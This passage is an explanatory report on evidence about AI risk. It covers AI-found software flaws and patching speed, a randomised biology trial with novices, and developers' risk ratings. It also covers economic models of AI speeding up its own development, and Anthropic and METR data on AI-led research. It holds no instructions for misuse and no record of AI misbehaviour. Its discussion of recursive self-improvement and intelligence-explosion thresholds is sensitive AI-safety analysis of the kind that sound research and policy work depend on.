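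The jump in exploitation may be more useful to attackers than the jump in finding flaws. When a company fixes a flaw, the fix often reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed it is still exposed. An attacker who can write exploits quickly could use these known flaws without discovering new ones.

### How quickly defenders can make repairs

The same ability helps people who protect software, but only if they can act on what the model finds. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News.

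Anthropic (2026) also publishes figures on its own search of open-source software. The figures cover all Claude models and run to November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report, with or without an outside review | 5,087 |
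| The maintainers released a fix, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic writes that some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

The number of flaws also overstates the danger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severe. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws. VulnCheck's later review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on Anthropic's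 dashboard. The ledger omits most of the findings, which may explain part of the gap.

VulnCheck knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic normally keeps the details private until maintainers have had time to respond, so the low count is weak evidence of what would happen if attackers had the same model and found the flaws first.

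Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. They found two critical flaws and reported them. The PHP project released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

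By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders clearly used AI to find the flaws, but it is less clear how much AI helped the attackers. The episode shows that defenders can find a flaw first and still have only days to protect millions of sites, though an organisation can take a site partly offline while it installs a fix.

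### A biology trial with novices

General models also do well on written tests of biology. By 2025 the best ones outperformed experts on some questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory.

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. A random draw assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests turned off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and producing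 a virus that researchers commonly use in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Only five of the 76 internet users (6.6 per cent) and four of the 77 AI users (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent of internet users, but this difference could also be due to chance.

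Hong and colleagues had expected AI to raise the success rate on the core tasks from about 19 per cent to 40 per cent. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out a meaningful benefit. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks pooled together, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. AI users also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

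The participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells is easier than following a description. People who used AI had a lower opinion of it by the end, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

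The trial compared AI with the internet directly. Its main result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models. But newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people with some training would be better at spotting the rest. Experts also get more out of a model because they know what to ask.

The trial was also easier than a real attack because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. So the five people who succeeded with the internet alone did not show that they could make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that was one of the trial's two funders, was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

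### Developers' own ratings

AI companies also judge the biological risk of their models before releasing them. Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

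Even the lower threshold is serious, because a known pathogen could kill a great many people. But the rating is a company's judgement about what a model might enable, often with a margin for caution, while the trial measured what beginners managed to do. A model could deserve the rating because it helps trained biologists, even if it is no use to most undergraduates. Opus 5.5 is also more than a year newer than the models in the trial. The rating and the trial result are therefore compatible, but neither is a good substitute for repeating the trial with current models.

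In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A company also has a commercial reason to avoid a rating that would require costlier safeguards, so outside testing would make its conclusions more credible.

### Evidence about catastrophe from benchmarks, trials and incidents

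Benchmarks let researchers compare each new model with earlier ones under the same conditions. They can show that a model can do one part of an attack, but a catastrophe would require someone to complete all the parts, including obtaining materials or getting past people trying to stop them. Failure on a benchmark is evidence of safety, but it can quickly go out of date, as when Mythos Preview finished the industrial simulation a month after failing it. The AI Security Institute also found that the model got further with more compute, so a test that uses little compute can underestimate what a wealthy attacker would achieve.

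A controlled trial measures whether access to AI changes what people can do, which is more relevant to misuse. But a trial of practical size can miss rare successes. Suppose AI raised a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous project from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. This tenfold increase would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried, yet there would be a 46 per cent chance that none of 77 beginners using AI succeeded in a trial. A trial also does not measure how many people would want to attempt such a project.

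Incidents involve real attackers and defenders, so they show things that simulations leave out, such as how quickly organisations install fixes. The public release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a disaster, even though it was about as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview. This is evidence against the idea that a model this good at hacking would cause a catastrophe as soon as people could use it. It is weaker evidence about stronger models, or about what attackers will do after more time to learn.

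Waiting for incidents is a much better way to learn in computer security than in biology, because a break-in to a decoy server hurts nobody and can warn everyone else, while the first biological incident could be the catastrophe. Governments therefore have to rely on trials for biology, and the most useful trials would test newer models with people who already have some laboratory training.

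## Economic models of AI speeding up its own development

How soon stronger AI models arrive depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and on whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Tests of current models don't show this timing. Economists have recently begun to model the process with tools they already used to study economic growth.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

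The original argument comes from Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also thought such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to a passage Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

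The argument shows at most that each machine could design a better one, not that the improvements would come faster or even stay the same size. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers also gave an example of how the thesis could fail, in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, as Good said, but the gains total only about 21 per cent.

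Research in other fields does tend to get harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept growing steadily because the industry kept adding researchers. Better chips gave designers better computers every year, but this feedback loop was too weak to make up for the increasing difficulty.

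AI might be different because it could supply much more of the research effort itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares AI speeding up its own development to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average. The Chicago reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Enrico Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium bricks would take the reactor past one, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

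### How the feedback loop works

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), is the most detailed attempt to find the equivalent number for AI. It examines the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without extra researchers or chips. Two of the economists work at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models, and explain in a note for METR (2026) that they want to know whether to expect capabilities to grow even faster than they have so far.

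Whether AI progress accelerates is a separate question from whether AI can do all the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Progress could slow down even after AI reached that point, if good ideas became scarce enough. It could also accelerate while people still did some of the work.

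The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute required, efficiency has doubled. The loop then has three links:

- Higher efficiency makes models more capable, because the same chips can train a stronger model.
- More capable models add to research effort, because they do some of the researchers' work.
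- More research effort leads to further gains in efficiency.

The last link has to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard growth model, in which

growth rate of efficiency = (research effort)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

up to a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose both are 1. When efficiency doubles, its growth rate halves unless research effort also doubles. If β were 2, effort would have to quadruple. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research, and it is the number of doublings in efficiency that one doubling of effort can sustain.

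Economists measure the strength of the other two links as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and the product is 0.6. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies research effort by about 1.5, but effort would have to double to keep the growth rate constant. With no new staff or chips, the growth rate would therefore fall by about a quarter with every doubling of efficiency. If effort instead rose 2.5 times, the growth rate would increase by a quarter with every doubling.

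A loop below the threshold cannot sustain itself, but it still increases the gains from added staff and chips. If hiring more researchers raises efficiency by 10 per cent and the product is 0.6, the better models add roughly another 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 25 per cent. AI companies are adding staff and chips very quickly, so even this kind of loop can make progress considerably faster.

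### The calibration

If progress has been steady, the return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency has tripled each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with three times as much compute tend to score about 7 points higher. This makes the response of capability to efficiency about 6.5 in the model's units, assuming that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal gain in compute.

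There is almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much it would have to add to meet the condition. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

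The calculation of the actual figure starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and in a recent survey Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain in productivity.

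Cunningham and colleagues describe this calibration as very rough. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because people do only part of the work and chips do much of the rest. Correcting for both problems would put the product further below 1.

But the return to research could be higher than 1. The threefold figure covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of efficiency growth, including 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for all stages of development combined. The table shows the results of their formula with these figures, keeping everything else the same.

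| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point | Product if AI has made research 4 times as productive | Product if AI has made research twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The loop would already be past the threshold if both the highest estimate of efficiency growth and the engineers' own estimate of productivity were correct. Together, those estimates probably overstate acceleration, but they show that the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If the same progress took more effort, the return to research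 would be lower.

The 9 per cent figure is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the average over those eight would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. They therefore conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period but could soon become so.

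Forecasters had mostly thought a large acceleration unlikely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines efficiency with the amount of compute, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave a median of 8 per cent. These forecasts are more than a year old and cover a large speed-up from any cause.

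### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI systems could supply the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers, but testing their ideas would still require chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute. More or better researchers might, for instance, choose experiments more carefully and run fewer of them.

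If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Whitfill and Wu show that, in this second case, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, partly because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

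Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of compute to staff when relative prices change by 1 per cent. If it is above 1, compute and staff are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of compute would not hold the research back.

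They then changed one assumption. Realistic experiments take more compute as frontier models grow, so research progress may depend on the number of near-frontier experiments rather than the total amount of compute. Each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. This model gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is theoretically impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

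Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the experiments model, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

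The result that favours an explosion is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, the estimate in the first model fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold for an explosion.

How much AI can speed up its own development depends heavily on how well small experiments predict results at full scale. If a test with a thousandth of the compute were a good guide, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this raises the level of progress but doesn't remove the compute bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

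Some evidence suggests that AI would have difficulty speeding up its own development without more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a study by Gundlach and others, which found that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. If this pattern holds, capabilities would level off once companies stopped adding training compute, even if AI kept finding better algorithms. But companies may have found such methods because they expected to have more compute each year. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute would have had more reason to look for methods that work at a small scale, as university groups already do.

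### Better AI researchers or more of them

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual model of an intelligence explosion, which begins when AI can do all AI research. Better algorithms then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find even better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that standard growth models treat enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

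Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. AI can become able to do a larger share of the tasks, and it can gain running efficiency, which is the amount of work it does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do.

An explosion requires AI to become cheaper to run and to learn to do more tasks, both fast enough. If AI only became cheaper to run, the tasks that still needed people would hold up everything else. If AI only learned to do more tasks, a company would have to spread the same chips over more kinds of work, without increasing the total amount of AI labour.

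For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model, with the same threshold of 1. Running efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The share of tasks is harder to estimate because no complete list of AI research tasks is public. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how long research tasks are, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra compute, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

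This second figure is probably too optimistic about automation. It uses 96 tasks from METR's tests to represent all AI research, and tasks with a clear measure of success may be easier to automate than choosing a research direction.

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates differ. The more robust result is that running efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the growth rate of running efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs would.

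In this model, a government that wanted to prevent an explosion would therefore do best to limit improvements in running efficiency. At the central estimate, reducing the return by about 6 per cent would be enough. Even that reduction could be difficult to achieve, because governments can count chips much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm, and companies want cheaper models for ordinary commercial reasons.

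The two papers are compatible, even though one puts the loop well below the threshold and the other puts it close to even, because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect AI has had on research so far. Tadepalli asks whether recent rates of improvement, if they continued, would eventually be enough to sustain an acceleration once AI did most of the work. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised. It also treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only a gain in running efficiency, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

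### Loops that run through the economy

All these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed. In practice, better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this feedback to an extended version of their model but don't estimate its strength.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the whole economy. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model's growth rate becomes infinite within six years. In a column about the research, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review), they write that automating 13 per cent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth, assuming that slow human tasks never hold back the rest. They think such bottlenecks matter in practice, and that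 only sufficiently fast automation of new tasks would overcome them.

Loops of this kind are slower because they involve building factories, power stations and data centres. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests five to 20 years, compared with a few months for a loop in algorithms alone. Loops that depend on construction are also easier to see and stop. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. An acceleration in algorithms could happen inside a few companies, using chips they already have.

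### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, useful for that work, from "broad" ones, useful in the rest of the economy. In 2010, Chalmers similarly distinguished an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, from the other abilities people care about, which would grow with it only if the two were closely connected.

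A narrow acceleration seems more likely in the near term because computers can check the results. If an AI system suggests changes that might speed up training, a program can measure their effects and discard the failures. Programs can also check much of the work in mathematics and software, but clinical trials would still be slow.

Self-sustaining progress in algorithms would bring gains in every field only if it kept improving AI's broad capabilities. In the model, these improvements could shrink as algorithms become more efficient, for example because AI lacks good data about practical work. AI might then improve its own training faster and faster while getting better only slowly at running a laboratory or managing a company.

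Even a narrow acceleration might not last. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would cut the total cost by just under half, and further improvements would reduce it very little. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double its speed.

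On the other hand, an AI system working only on algorithms might discover a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that progress could then spread quickly to other fields, because a shortage of data would no longer hold them back.

The distinction also matters for catastrophic risk. In a narrow acceleration, AI would probably get better at hacking, because an attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails within minutes. Its ability to help with laboratory biology might improve much more slowly.

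## Data and trials on AI doing AI research

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from AI companies, where researchers use the strongest models first. Anthropic has published several figures about its own work, each measuring something different.

| Anthropic's figure | How the company produced it |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of its code in May 2026 | It counted the lines added to its production code that it could trace to Claude |
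| The typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | It counted lines of code |
| Research staff produced about 4 times as much with AI in March 2026 | It polled 130 employees and took the median answer |
| Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026 | It had its own models rate the work |

### AI-written code

Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The company considers 80 per cent a conservative figure, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining 20 per cent includes files that no person wrote by hand. By September 2026 the share was over 90 per cent, according to an October securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Some of this increase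 may come from a change in what the company counted, since in May its leaders already put the share at 90 per cent or more if it included scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. Compilers have generated nearly all machine instructions for decades, but that share doesn't measure how productive programmers are.

Code per engineer is a little more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 once Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic writes that the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer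 in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not speed up the development of the next model by four years.

According to the securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If code output measured productivity well, engineers would have become over five times as productive in a single quarter, which is hard to believe even if the company calculated the two figures differently.

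Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of an engineer's job is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, even instant coding would only double output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people now do much less planning and review per line, either because Claude does some of it or because the extra code gets less attention. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

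Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development is more relevant to self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the February figure at less than 1 per cent. People still supervised the work, and who "led" a project is a matter of judgement, which Anthropic left to its own models.

OpenAI's public evidence is harder to interpret. The company had aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. When it released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. OpenAI also reports that the share of research compute going to coding agents rose a hundredfold, which reflects how much work it now gives agents but not how much they achieve.

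### Staff estimates and trials with developers

In March, Anthropic asked its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The poll covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoided one problem with counting code. The median answer was a gain of about fourfold, but Anthropic expects the true gain to be lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

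The clearest evidence that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work comes from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

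The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers used models from early 2025 that were far weaker than today's. Their misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. They thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, an estimated fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error at a different company with better tools, but the example shows how large such an error can be.

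METR's first trial had found that AI slowed developers down, but a larger trial, begun in August 2025 and reported in February 2026, seemed to show the opposite. Developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

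Trials that compare developers working with and without AI get harder to run as AI improves, because the developers who benefit most from it are the least willing to work without it. Even a perfect trial would measure only how quickly developers finish individual tasks, and progress in AI also depends on which tasks they choose and how long experiments take to run.

### Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

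To measure the result of this work directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

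Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public part of the evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index had understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

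METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled from a rate of 1 to 2, then on a simple reading AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Progress without AI would run at 1.2, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. This is much less than the fourfold gain that staff reported, but both figures could be roughly right, since faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

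A doubling also does not show that progress has become self-sustaining. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff during this period. Nobody has shown that each point on the index now raises research productivity by 15 per cent, the increase that Cunningham and colleagues calculated self-sustaining progress would require.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers. METR received no payment, and it could disclose that evidence had been removed and which of its conclusions depended on that evidence. Much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled whether METR's conclusion was right.

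The finding seems to have surprised the people who produced it, which is one reason to take it seriously. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, where one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump with Mythos.

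### A research project run by agents

AI agents do best at research when a computer can score the result. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which the model tries to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a real speed-up in training, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was.

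A more demanding project, also from April 2026, concerned whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This could matter for safety if people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Performance on the task had a floor, which was how well the weak model did alone, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Researchers then measured

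share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60 per cent accuracy and the ceiling 80, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65 per cent. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings with each other, recovered 97 per cent.

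The agents had much more working time than the people. They spent 800 hours in total, whereas two people working an ordinary week would spend about 80. But the agents' compute cost only about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour, and a company could run many more agents at once.

A larger limitation is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, though the researchers' methods might have failed to transfer too. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents may have found methods that suited that particular set-up. The project is therefore strong evidence that agents can design experiments to raise a given score, but weaker evidence that they can produce findings a company could use in its best models.

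Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher. It deliberately selected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51 per cent. However, at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

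### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts more directly. It aimed to measure "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments and draw the right conclusions, separately from coding skill. The model or person being assessed only describes experiments and interprets the results. In every case, Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs all the code.

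The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The researcher could use one H100, a chip made for AI, for up to 40 hours on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model's score is the compute the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of H100 time and the model used 20, the model scores 2.

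Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123 including salary.

The quality of the final result has grown much more steadily. Relative to the expert's result, it doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Models are therefore reaching a good result much sooner, but their final results are not improving any faster than before. This could happen if most of the gains on a task come early, because a slightly better series of experiments could then match the expert's final score many hours sooner without going far beyond it.

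Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted or combined published methods, some changed a method, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. They also found no new components in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either, so the test can't show whether people are better at inventing methods. It does show that matching an expert over 40 hours on one chip doesn't require a new idea.

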